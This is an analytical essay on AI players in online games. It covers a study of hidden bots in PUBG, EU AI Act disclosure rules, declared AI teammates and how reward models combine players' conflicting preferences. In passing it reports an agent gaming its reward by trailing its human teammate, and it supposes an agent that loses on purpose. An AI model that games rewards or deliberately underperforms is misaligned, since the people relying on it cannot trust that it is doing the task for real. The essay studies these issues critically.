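The reported percentages seem to be log-scale regression results read as percentages. This reading is unreliable when people often go a week without playing. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add 1 first, which makes the result depend on the unit of time. Going from no play to ten minutes raises the logarithm by ln 11 ≈ 2.4 if time is in minutes, but only by ln(1 + 1/6) ≈ 0.15 if it is in hours. Yang and her co-authors ran the alternative model to deal with this problem.

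The increase is about one extra match a month. It is large as a percentage because these people hardly played. Those who later met bots had averaged about three minutes a week beforehand. Unless the data missed many of their matches, the results may not apply to people who play every evening.

Beginners gained the most, but skilled players also played more. Yang suggests they did so because the bots keep beginners in the game long enough to become worthy opponents. Skilled players may also have enjoyed the easier targets. Playing with friends increased most among people who had previously preferred random teammates.

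### Who met the bots

PUBG's studio did not choose at random which players faced AI opponents, as it would have in an ideal experiment, so Yang and her co-authors grouped players by the matches they played after the change. The unexposed group played only matches without AI, while players in the exposed group played only matches with AI once they had played their first.

This sorting can create an apparent effect by itself, because a player can meet a bot only in a week when she plays. Suppose someone plays one match every four weeks, whatever the studio does. She averages 0.25 matches a week, but she plays one in the week she first meets a bot, so her play seems to jump.

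The results for playing with friends contain a jump like this. The share of matches played with friends rose by 0.34 in the week of first exposure, on a scale from 0 to 1, but was only 0.08 to 0.11 higher in the following eight weeks. (Weeks without any play evidently count as zero.)

The smaller, lasting increase is better evidence that the bots had an effect, but it could also arise because people often play in spells. Someone who returns to PUBG after a break may meet a bot on her first evening and then play for several weeks, as she would have done anyway. The researchers could test for this by comparing how much each unexposed player plays before and after her first match following the change, to see whether her play also increases.

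Several of the researchers' checks do support the result. In the weeks before exposure, the two groups' habits changed in parallel. Past play hardly predicted who would meet a bot or when, with only 1 of 104 estimates statistically significant. When the researchers paired exposed players with unexposed ones who had similar histories, they found nearly the same increases.

But these checks can't show what a player was about to do. Some people in the unexposed group may have chosen PUBG's human-only modes. *PUBG brings controversial bots to PC servers*, which survives in an unsigned copy, also says that players at higher levels would probably see fewer bots.

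Yang and her co-authors calculated how large an unmeasured difference between matched players would have to be to undo their results. In the worst case, the result for playing time would lose its statistical significance if such a difference made one player's odds of meeting bots 1.8 times the other's. Being keener to play that month could plausibly raise a player's odds that much.

### The pandemic months

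The study period includes the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had more time for games. The main analysis adjusts for each week separately, which removes anything that affected all players equally in a given week. But the pandemic affected some players differently from others. For example, a student sent home from university had more free time, while a nurse probably had less.

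Yang and her co-authors first left out the 42 people who had started playing after 1 March 2020, which barely changed the results. This rules out an influx of new players as the explanation, but not existing players having more free time.

The researchers also replaced the weekly adjustment with the number of confirmed cases in the United States. The estimated effect on games fell from about 0.17 to 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, and the effect on time fell from about 0.49 to 0.28. They call these results consistent with the main ones because both effects are still positive and significant.

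Pandemic case numbers are the same for every player in a given week, so the weekly adjustment had already accounted for them, and the fall in the estimate does not show that the pandemic caused half of the effect. Without that adjustment, the estimate depends more on how the exposed players' own habits changed and less on the comparison with everyone else. The fall therefore suggests that unexposed players were playing less over these months, and that much of the reported effect comes from their decline. The bots may have kept people in the game who would otherwise have stopped playing, or the unexposed group may have contained more people who were losing interest anyway.

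### Confidence or easier targets?

Yang and her co-authors propose that the bots affected players through self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability, and through a sense of responsibility to the team. Because players couldn't tell who was a bot, they could take their wins as a sign that they were improving. They then felt able to contribute to a team and played more with friends.

The researchers inferred these feelings from gameplay. They measured self-efficacy by how far away a player's opponents were when she eliminated them, and responsibility by how often she damaged an opponent whom a teammate then finished off. Both measures rose after the bots arrived, but they could have risen just because the new opponents were easier to hit.

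The bots seem to have been easy to beat. On average, they eliminated opponents from only 2.7 metres away, and 92.5 per cent of the players in the study had averaged a greater distance before the bots arrived. By the researchers' measure of skill, the bots were much worse than the average human.

The researchers also interviewed ten people who had played at least ten matches with AI and ten without. All ten said they would rather keep playing after a run of successful matches than after a run without a single elimination. This preference is believable, but it doesn't show that success has to come from beating opponents who might be human.

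Some interviews suggest that hiding the bots was unnecessary. One player felt more relaxed in AI matches because the bots were less challenging, and tried out weapons and tactics there. Another went to AI matches for easy eliminations after a bad run. Both knew they were in AI matches and liked them for that reason. But other players said the AI was smarter than they had expected, which supports the idea that the bots' resemblance to people mattered.

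A studio could separate these explanations by randomly assigning players to matches with no AI, labelled AI or unlabelled AI. If players facing labelled AI played as much as those facing unlabelled AI, the benefit would come from easier matches, and the studio would not need to hide which opponents are AI.

### What the extra play shows about preferences

Hours played are a revealed preference, but they show what a player wants only if she knows what she is choosing. Suppose she values beating a person at 1 and beating a bot at 0.2. She used to beat one person per match, and now she beats one person and two bots.

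If she thinks all three opponents were people, the match is worth 3 to her. If the game labels the bots, the match is worth 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. If the game doesn't label them but she knows that two of the three were bots, the match is still worth 1.4, because each win has a one in three chance of being over a person. In this example, hiding which opponents are bots makes the match seem better only if she underestimates how many there are.

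She would still choose the match with bots if she knew the truth, because 1.4 is more than the 1 she got before. But another player might find it humiliating to be given bots to beat, and value each one at −0.2. A match like hers would then be worth only 0.6 to him, so he would prefer to play without bots. If the studio hides them and he believes all his opponents are human, he will play more anyway, and his hours will look the same as hers.

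Players may also enjoy the uncertainty itself. A match can be more exciting when any opponent might be a person, even if the player knows how many bots there are. A studio can respect this preference by telling players the number of bots in advance while leaving individual bots unlabelled.

PUBG's players weren't completely deceived, since they knew that some opponents were AI and could identify them in the match records afterwards. Yang told George Mason University that obviously artificial opponents could make an achievement feel less valuable. If that is true, some players want to beat people, and a hidden bot only makes them feel as if they had.

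### What players say and what studios do

Games writers have complained about hidden AI players. In PC Gamer's *Don't worry, Battlefield 6 is only putting bots in your matches*, the writer describes thinking he was doing well, then discovering he had been playing bots. The discovery made him want to take a break, which is the opposite of what the bots were for. But he was happy with bots in practice matches or in empty places.

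One writer's reaction is weak evidence of how common this feeling is. The ten PUBG interviews aren't much better evidence, because the interviewees had all played ten AI matches, which excludes anyone who hated those matches enough to avoid them.

Surveys of AI in games cover a much broader subject than hidden AI players. Bhide, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited players through personal contacts, social media, Reddit and Discord, and left out anyone over 45. They reported demand for smarter computer-controlled characters and scepticism about using AI to make money. But someone can want smarter enemies in a story game and still object to hidden AI opponents in a competitive match. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2026) take a better approach in *It depends on where AI is used*, comparing attitudes to different uses of AI. A survey on hidden AI players would need to ask about practice, casual and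 ranked matches separately, and whether people mind being told only afterwards.

Studios' rules suggest that they expect players to object. *Look out for AI bots in normal matches on the test server*, another press report that survives in an unsigned copy, says that PUBG's developer called bots a controversial topic among its players and kept them out of ranked matches. There is also a practical reason to exclude them, since a rank earned against weak bots is a poor measure of how someone compares with other people.

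During the open beta of *Battlefield 6*, a military shooter from EA, AI soldiers appeared only in playlists called Training Grounds. One of these playlists put up to 16 people in a match and filled the remaining places with AI, according to the studio, quoted in PC Gamer. The playlists disappeared once a player passed the first 15 ranks, and people who didn't want AI soldiers could play the same mode without them.

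This arrangement gives beginners easier opponents without misleading them. It also provides better evidence of what people want than hours played in PUBG, because players choose between two versions of the same mode and know which one contains AI. A beginner might still pick the training version because its matches are easier rather than because she likes playing against AI.

### What EU law requires

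In the European Union, studios may now have to tell players when they are dealing with AI. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on Article 50 in July that count exchanges of actions, as well as conversation, as interaction. They include AI that acts in a virtual environment where people can perceive it. An AI player that shoots at people and dodges their shots seems to fit this description. A bot that follows a few fixed rules might not count as an AI system, since the guidelines exclude simple automatic responses, although their examples are things like out-of-office emails.

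The final guidelines give less support than the draft to a studio that argues everyone knows video games contain AI. The draft listed interactions with AI-enabled non-player characters in a video game as an obvious case. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* explains that such characters now count as obvious only if the nature of the game makes clear that no other person is involved. The exception for obvious cases should also apply only when there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience.

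An unlabelled AI player in a match full of people seems to fail that test, because a human could be in its place. A dragon in a single-player game would normally pass it. Chambers, a lawyer who advises games companies, notes in *Same NPC, different rules* that the duty to disclose also depends partly on a game's actual audience, so a character that is obviously artificial to adults may need a label in a game for children.

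Video Games Europe (2026), an industry body, had asked the Commission to exclude AI-enabled video games from Article 50. It argued that players understand that game worlds and characters are fictional, and that repeated labels would spoil the game and soon go unnoticed. The point about repeated labels is reasonable, but a player who knows that a soldier is fictional may still not know whether a person or a hidden AI is controlling him.

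It is less clear whether a studio has to label each AI player. The European Commission lets providers choose how to inform people, as long as the information is clear and arrives by the first interaction. A message before the match saying that some opponents are AI might be enough, since it tells players that they will interact with AI, though not when. Match records that identify the bots afterwards would come too late. Video Games Europe suggested using the terms of service, but few people read them and they seem unlikely to count as clear.

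The rules could also affect AI that takes over for a disconnected player. The substitutes in *Korona:Nemesis* worked because nobody noticed them, but a commercial game that copied the idea would probably have to tell the remaining players. The guidelines exempt systems developed and used only for scientific research, and give the example of testing whether people can distinguish AI from humans in conversation. A studio that ran a similar test to improve its own product probably couldn't rely on this exemption.

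These conclusions are tentative because the guidelines are not binding. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

### Teammates that don't pretend

Some studios are building AI that players know is AI. KRAFTON, the company behind PUBG, ran a public beta of an AI teammate called PUBG Ally from 17 to 30 June 2026. It played alongside one person on one map and could talk in English, Korean or Chinese.

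NVIDIA, which supplied much of the technology, published an interview in which the developers explain how Ally works. Speech recognition turns what the player says into text. A small language model then retrieves short written descriptions of the match, such as how much ammunition Ally has left, and chooses what Ally says and does. Separate rules control movement and aiming, which can't wait for the language model. Everything runs on the player's computer because larger models accessed over the internet often responded too slowly.

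The developers say that people in their tests valued how quickly Ally responded. A critic for PCGamesN had a much worse experience. His AI teammate, named Ella, marked an enemy more than 200 metres away and then said there were no enemies in sight. She told him that a supply crate had gone when it was still there. She also reminded him every few minutes that she was only an encyclopedia with legs, and refused to talk about anything except the game.

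Neither account shows what most players thought, since the developers were promoting Ally and the critic was one person. But the critic's complaints show what can go wrong when nobody is trying to fool the player. He mostly objected to false or inconsistent information, which would be just as annoying from a human. His only complaint that Ally wasn't enough like a friend was about its lack of banter.

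Ubisoft's prototype, Teammates, puts the player in a shooter with AI soldiers who follow spoken orders, such as hiding behind a car and waiting for a signal to fire. Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026) reports that early versions took more than three seconds to respond. The team cut this to 1.5 seconds, partly by using faster models and letting a soldier start moving as soon as the language model had produced its first instruction. One engineer said that players won't perceive a slow character as intelligent, even if it does the right thing. This is the developers' view of what players need, and it doesn't show whether people enjoyed playing with the soldiers.

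### How human does a declared AI need to be?

A declared AI teammate doesn't have to pass for a person. It still has to understand ordinary language and respond at conversational speed, and its partner has to be able to follow what it is doing, as the Hanabi experiments suggested.

Players who use AI matches to prepare for human ones get better practice from opponents that move and react like people, whether or not those opponents are labelled as AI. Limits on reaction speed also matter for fairness. But a labelled opponent doesn't need a believable username or human-sounding excuses, since these only serve to make players think it is human.

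Labels may also change how people behave towards the AI. Carroll and colleagues found that some people tested their partner's reactions instead of cooking with it, and people lied to Cicero more often than to each other. An agent trained on matches between humans has learned how people treat each other. If it is labelled as AI, teammates might stop rescuing it or send it into fights they expect to lose. Developers would therefore need to train and test it with people who know it is an AI.

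Some of that different treatment could be useful. Suppose a human at the corner is carrying the power cells, and one teammate has to stay behind so that the others can escape. Many people would be happy for the AI to stay behind every time, since it doesn't mind being defeated. An agent that copied human players would often run instead.

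## Whose preferences should win when players disagree?

To train an agent on players' preferences, a studio usually shows people pairs of clips, asks which they prefer, and trains a reward model to score clips as those people would. The studio then trains the agent to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. Each clip gets only one score, so when players disagree, the score can't match everyone's preferences, and often nobody has decided whose it should match.

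### Teaching an agent one preference

Jelley and colleagues used a reward model to teach their *Bleeding Edge* agent which jumppad to take. After extra training on 300 selected recordings, the agent reached a jumppad in most attempts, but it still varied among the three. The researchers wanted it to take only the left-hand one, a preference a game designer might have.

A program standing in for a designer compared 1,000 of the agent's recorded attempts in pairs, which gave about 500,000 comparisons. Attempts that reached the left-hand jumppad ranked highest, followed by those that reached another jumppad and then failures. The faster attempt won any tie.

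The reward model gives each clip a score r. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that someone prefers one clip to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two clips with equal scores each win half the time, and a clip that leads by 1.39 wins 80 per cent of the time. This is the Boltzmann model of noisy choice with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

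The reward model needed only about 100 comparisons to predict over 90 per cent of the preferences it had not seen. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many in less than an hour. The agent then trained on 9,600 more attempts, about a day of play, which made it more likely to repeat actions from high-scoring attempts. By the end it consistently took the left-hand jumppad.

The right-hand jumppad looks just as easy to reach, but after the same training the agent reached it in only about 40 per cent of attempts. Half of the starting points are on the right, yet only 1 per cent of the agent's earlier successful runs to that jumppad had begun there. From those starting points the agent almost never did anything the reward model would reward, so training had little to reinforce. The researchers solved this by first training the agent to copy the highest-scoring 20 per cent of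 its recorded attempts.

A studio could have the same trouble with any behaviour its agent rarely shows. An agent that hardly ever guards a healer will take a long time to learn to guard one, however highly players rate guarding.

The program's preferences also never contradicted one another, which makes this an easy case. Real players would give conflicting answers.

### Five players and three styles

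Suppose five players compare clips of an agent that attacks, supports its teammates or goes for the objective. Three of them rank the styles attack, support, objective. The other two rank them support, objective, attack. If everyone compares every pair, the results are:

| Style | Wins against attack | Wins against support | Wins against objective | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
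| Support | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Objective | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Attack beats each of the other styles by 3 votes to 2, but support has the most wins in total. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these 15 answers gives objective a score of 0, attack 1.24 and support 1.55. It predicts that players will prefer support to attack 58 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of them do.

This happens because, at the best fit, each style's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For the support style, the model predicts 5 × (0.58 + 0.82) = 7 wins. A style with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the styles by total wins, even where that contradicts a direct vote.

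Ranking options by their total pairwise wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that reward models of this kind follow this rule whenever they pool answers from people with different preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces these models' central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in a tournament.

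A studio could also take a majority vote on each pair first and train only on the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this, and that it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority votes they win. Attack wins two, support one and objective none, so the same five players' answers would now produce an attacking agent.

Both results are defensible. Support is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while attack is most players' favourite and wins every vote. Halpern and colleagues describe the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A studio that relied on it could end up with an inoffensive bot that nobody looks forward to meeting.

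The second stage of training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in how often the agent plays each style. Suppose the agent starts by playing all three styles equally often, and the studio uses the formula from human-regularized learning with these scores as the rewards. At λ = 1, the agent supports 51 per cent of the time and attacks 38 per cent. At λ = 0.1, it supports 95 per cent of the time, and the majority hardly ever sees its favourite style.

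How often each style appears in the clips also affects which one wins. The example assumed that every pair of styles came up equally often, but Jelley and colleagues took their clips from the agent's own attempts, so its existing behaviour can decide the result. If the agent rarely goes for the objective, players will see few such clips, and support will get fewer of the comparisons it wins most easily. When attack and support are equally common and objective makes up less than a fifth of the clips, attack gets the highest score.

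Halpern and colleagues discuss a similar problem with near-duplicates. Ten almost identical clips of one style can change the scores of the other styles, although the studio learns nothing new about players from them. A proposed remedy is to give less weight to clips that closely resemble others. Someone then has to decide what counts as close, which is as hard here as it was when measuring human-likeness.

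### How much players care

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the three players who favour attack value it at 10, support at 9 and objective at 0, and the other two value support at 10, objective at 5 and attack at 0. Support then has a higher total value than attack, 47 to 30. If the first three instead value support at only 1, and the other two value objective at 9 and attack at 8, each player's ranking stays the same, but attack now has the higher total, 46 to 23.

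Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each option from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so their feedback teaches it to stop mentioning the grants, which seriously harms the few who need them.

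Suppose an agent in a game shows on-screen warnings when enemies approach. Of 100 players, 90 find the warnings slightly annoying, which we can count as a loss of 1 each. The other 10 are deaf and can't hear footsteps, so they gain 20 each. The warnings produce a total gain of 200 and a total loss of 90, but the players vote 90 to 10 against them.

More decisive answers don't solve the problem, because someone who always picks the clip she prefers reveals nothing about how much she prefers it. Suppose players value each style between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably they pick the one they value more. Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which, when η is large, a pooled reward model can in the worst case choose a style worth η times less to the players than the best one. No rule that uses one comparison from each anonymous player can guarantee a factor smaller than about η/2. A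 real set of players may be much easier to satisfy than these worst cases.

According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal how different kinds of preference are distributed, under certain assumptions. How long people take to answer also gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

The studio can also look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each option, and tested them on people's preferences about chatbot answers. Some of the people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. One of the new models did so 13 per cent of the time when the researchers used the bottom of each answer's range as its score.

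A game studio could use the bottom of the range in the same way, to avoid behaviour that a few players hate, but this would give those players something close to a veto. For the on-screen warnings, a simpler answer is to let each player switch them on or off.

### Cycles and mixtures

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose one player ranks the styles attack, support, objective, a second ranks them support, objective, attack, and a third ranks them objective, attack, support. Attack then beats support by 2 votes to 1, support beats objective by 2 to 1, and objective beats attack by 2 to 1. Whichever style the studio picks, two of the three players prefer the same alternative. Each style gets three votes in total across its two comparisons, so a reward model gives all three the same score and the agent falls back on its previous behaviour.

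Researchers in social choice theory have long studied how groups turn their members' differing preferences into decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that AI developers should use this theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine it.

One proposal is to choose at random when votes form a cycle. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability so that no other option or lottery would beat it in an average majority vote. It gives each style a probability of one third for the three players above, but always picks attack for the five players, because attack wins every vote. Nash learning trains an agent towards such a lottery directly from comparisons, without first scoring every clip.

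Using a lottery to decide whose preferences the agent follows suits a game better than most other decisions, because players expect some variety between matches. The agent would have to draw one style at the start of each match and keep to it, so that it doesn't mix plans from different styles.

Another proposal is to train several agents. Halpern and colleagues describe work that fits a small set of reward models whose combined answers match how people split. For the five players, a studio could fill 60 per cent of the AI places with attacking agents and 40 per cent with supporting ones. Each player would sometimes get the kind they prefer, and the bots would vary more than copies of a single compromise agent. But a player who gets the other kind would have it for the whole match.

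Changing the voting rule doesn't fix every fault in a reward model. A network scores all clips with the same parameters, so raising the score of one clip changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, some reward models can score one option above another even when everyone prefers the other. A studio can easily check for this by looking at the pairs on which all its players agreed.

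### What a match changes

A chatbot can give two users different answers because each user has a separate conversation. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn one person's preferences from a few comparisons by relating those preferences to other people's.

The same idea works for a game with one human player. In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a set of opponents for the one-on-one fighting game *Street Fighter II*. Some are defensive, some rely on special moves, and others play like cowards or beginners. After each match, a language model reads the player's results and comments and chooses the next opponent. The researchers report that players in a small study enjoyed the system. If a player says she is tired of cowardly opponents, the system can stop choosing them without affecting anyone else.

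In a team match, all the players experience the same agent's behaviour. Suppose 60 per cent of players want an AI teammate to stay with the healer and 40 per cent want it to save the power cells. Three human teammates picked at random will all agree in only 28 per cent of matches (0.6³ + 0.4³). If the four opponents' preferences about the agent's behaviour split the same way, all seven people will agree in 3 per cent of matches.

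The studio could raise these figures by grouping players with similar preferences, or by letting a team choose its AI teammate before the match. Both make matchmaking slower, and a studio that needs bots because too few people are queuing can't be very selective about whom it groups together.

The two teams also disagree about who should win. In a match between two teams of four people who all care equally about winning, these preferences cancel out. If an AI agent takes one player's place, three people want its team to win and four want it to lose. Giving everyone equal weight would then mean the agent should lose on purpose, whether the studio counted votes or added up how much people cared. The opponents would soon find this dull, since most of them want to win a real contest.

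It makes sense, then, to leave who wins out of the agent's reward for pleasing people and to count what both teams can want. Wang and colleagues hypothesize, based on earlier industry research and their own experience as players, that players enjoy opponents who are about as skilled as they are, use advanced techniques and differ from one another. Teammates and opponents might also agree that an agent shouldn't react faster than a person can or keep attacking a beginner who has just returned to the fight.

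The result of a match will still influence what people say about it, and players who have just lost may call a fair opponent unfair. A studio could reduce this bias by comparing only matches that ended the same way, or by asking people who did not play in them.

### Helping one person to shine

Teammates also care about more than winning. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players of *Honor of Kings*, a game between teams of five, what they wanted from a match. Half ranked in the top 1 per cent of players and half in the top 30 per cent. The participants voted for a high MVP (most valuable player) score more often than for winning. The other popular goals were taking part in more of the action, having more highlight moments and collecting more resources.

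The researchers started with Wukong, a strong agent trained only to win, and trained it further to help a human teammate reach these goals. When they simply added the human's success to the agent's reward, the agent followed its teammate around for the whole game, and the team won far less often. The agent had been earning rewards for things the human would have achieved anyway.

Gao and colleagues therefore first trained a network to predict how well a human would do alongside the ordinary agent, then rewarded the new agent only for improvements over that prediction. Suppose a player would normally collect five resources from a given position. The new agent gets no credit for standing next to her while she collects five, but if it leaves a monster for her and she collects six, it gets credit for one.

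In each test, a participant and four copies of an agent played against a team of AI characters, and the participant didn't know which agent it was.

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with the new agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
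| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Participants won less often with the new agent but gave it higher ratings. The fall in wins may be partly due to chance. Each person played 20 matches, so if they split these evenly between the agents, each win rate is based on 150 matches and neither fall is as large as its standard error. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations of 10,000 games per agent, and we would expect an agent with goals besides winning to win somewhat less often.

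The study is good evidence that players can find an agent trained only to win a worse teammate than one that wins a little less. It is much weaker evidence about disagreement between players, because each match had only one human. Only one player can take a given monster, so an agent with two human teammates would have had to choose which of them to leave it for. Human opponents might also not enjoy facing four AI players who are all trying to create highlights for a teammate.

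Gao and colleagues also gave the agent the same four goals for everyone, based on what the group had said. Someone who cares only about winning would be worse off with this teammate. The researchers added an optional setting that makes the agent concentrate on winning when its estimate of the team's position falls below a threshold. They suggest basing the threshold on how much people value winning, so the studio must again decide which people's views to use.

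### When players have a reason to mislead

If players know that their answers will shape the agent, some may lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward lying. In the example with five players, the three who favour attack could claim to prefer objective to support. Support would then have four wins and objective five, so attack would lead with six.

The other two players could respond by ranking objective first. Objective would then win with seven points, ahead of attack with six and support with two. All five players would get an agent that goes for the objective, although they all prefer support to that.

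Players' preferences can still conflict when a studio infers them from behaviour instead of asking. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI system that acts for several people and has to infer each person's preferences from that person's behaviour. The designer chooses how to combine their interests, for instance by adding them up or by considering only whoever does worst.

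These two methods can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the agent staying at the corner is worth 5 to the healer and 1 to each of her two human teammates, while the agent running with the cells is worth 0 to her and 4 to each of them. Running has the higher total, 8 against 7, but staying leaves the worst-off player with 1 instead of 0.

Players may try to influence whichever method the designer picks. The healer might deliberately wander into danger so that the agent learns to guard her. Fickinger and colleagues study cases where people care mostly about what the agent does later and little about how their own demonstrations turn out. They prove that if the designer wants each person to have a best strategy whatever the others do, and wants the agent's choice to involve no chance, the agent must either choose between just two courses of action or let one person decide. The proof adapts a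 voting theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

They also ran a small simulation in which two people with different goals each demonstrated a route across a grid. The second person did best by acting naturally when the goals overlapped, but when the goals conflicted, a program found a misleading route that served her better.

Misleading the agent usually costs something, though. In their model, a person's total payoff is

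α × (payoff from her own play) + (1 − α) × (payoff from what the agent does later)

where α is the weight of her own play. Suppose that playing helpless costs the healer 2 points in her own matches and gains her 5 from a more protective agent. At α = 0.5 she comes out 1.5 points ahead, but at α = 0.8 she loses 0.6. Above α = 5/7, or about 71 per cent, it doesn't pay. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, prove a general result of this kind, that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions.

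Records of ordinary matches are harder to fake than survey answers, because few people will play badly for weeks to change a bot, while giving a false answer takes almost no effort. Opponents' behaviour is the exception, because feints are part of normal play. An agent that took it as an honest sign of what the opponent wanted would be easy to fool.

### How hard it is for eight to agree

Even honest players and agents would need time to reach a shared view. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how many messages a group of people and AI systems need to exchange before they agree. Each member starts with different beliefs about a set of objectives, and agreement means that their estimates of every objective end up within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of messages is at most on the order of

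MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of people and AI systems, and D is the largest number of states that any of the tasks can be in. Going from one person and one AI system to the eight places in a match multiplies the first term by 16 and the second by 4⁷, which is 16,384. D is also huge in a game, because players can be arranged on the map in so many ways.

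A studio could still build a good teammate despite these figures. The formula is an upper limit and leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the number of messages needed, and an agent can learn most of what it needs before the match starts. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which rules out a general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents becomes extremely large. The practical advice for a studio is to use a few objectives and a coarse description of the game. Halving the number of objectives, for example, cuts the second term to an eighth.

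The bounds also do little to resolve conflicts of interest, because agreement here means that everyone makes nearly the same estimate of the same quantity. Even if all eight agreed exactly on how much the healer wants the agent to stay and how much her teammates want it to run, they would still need a rule for choosing between those preferences.

### Who gets a vote?

The studio could count only the preferences of **the agent's human teammates**. They depend on it throughout the match, and the *Honor of Kings* study suggests that it can do a lot for them while winning only slightly less often. The main objection is that teammates can enjoy things that make the game worse for other players. For example, three friends might love an agent that traps a beginner at her starting point and taunts her.

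Counting **everyone in the match** would protect the beginner, and opponents spend their time on the game just as teammates do. But opponents can't have a say in individual moves, because they want the agent to fail. At the corner, the healer and the four opponents want the agent to stay, while her two human teammates want it to run. The opponents' votes would make it stay, by 5 to 2.

This objection is much weaker if players vote on general rules before they know which side the agent will be on. A player who may have the agent as a teammate today and an opponent tomorrow has reason to want it to be loyal to its team and play fairly, but no reason to want it to throw matches.

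**The wider community** of players can settle questions that seven strangers have no time to discuss during a fight. Its answers give the agent one standard that people can learn and rely on. A few friends also can't easily rig a vote among thousands. However, people who aren't in a match then outvote those who are. A group that always wants its healer rescued would get an agent that runs instead, because most players elsewhere prefer to save the cells. The community's norms may also be bad, so some limits have to come from outside it.

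That leaves **the studio**, whose preferences are the easiest to use. Jelley and colleagues' method needs only one designer and an hour of comparisons, and a designer can look after newcomers and former players, whom a vote among current players would leave out. The studio is also responsible for what its agent does. But it wants revenue, so its interests can differ from the players'. When people played for longer after PUBG added bots, the studio would have benefited even if those people would have objected to the bots.

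In practice, studios already make many of these decisions. In *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) describe Shūkai, an agent that serves as a training partner in the fighting game *Naruto Mobile*. They trained it on 13 per cent of the game's characters, and it played consistently well with the full roster. They also gave it extra rewards intended to make it behave as people expect. They report that the game has over 100 million registered users, so a habit that bothers 1 per cent of them would bother over a million people. Wang and colleagues report that learning agents in *Naruto Mobile* have attracted new players, which is good for the studio but does not show what existing players think of the agents.

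A studio can give players more say while keeping control by building several agents it is willing to run, describing how each behaves, and letting teams choose between them before a match. The teams' choices would be better evidence of what they prefer than hours played, as with the *Battlefield 6* playlists. Opponents would have no part in that choice, so the studio would need to ask them separately what they are willing to play against.
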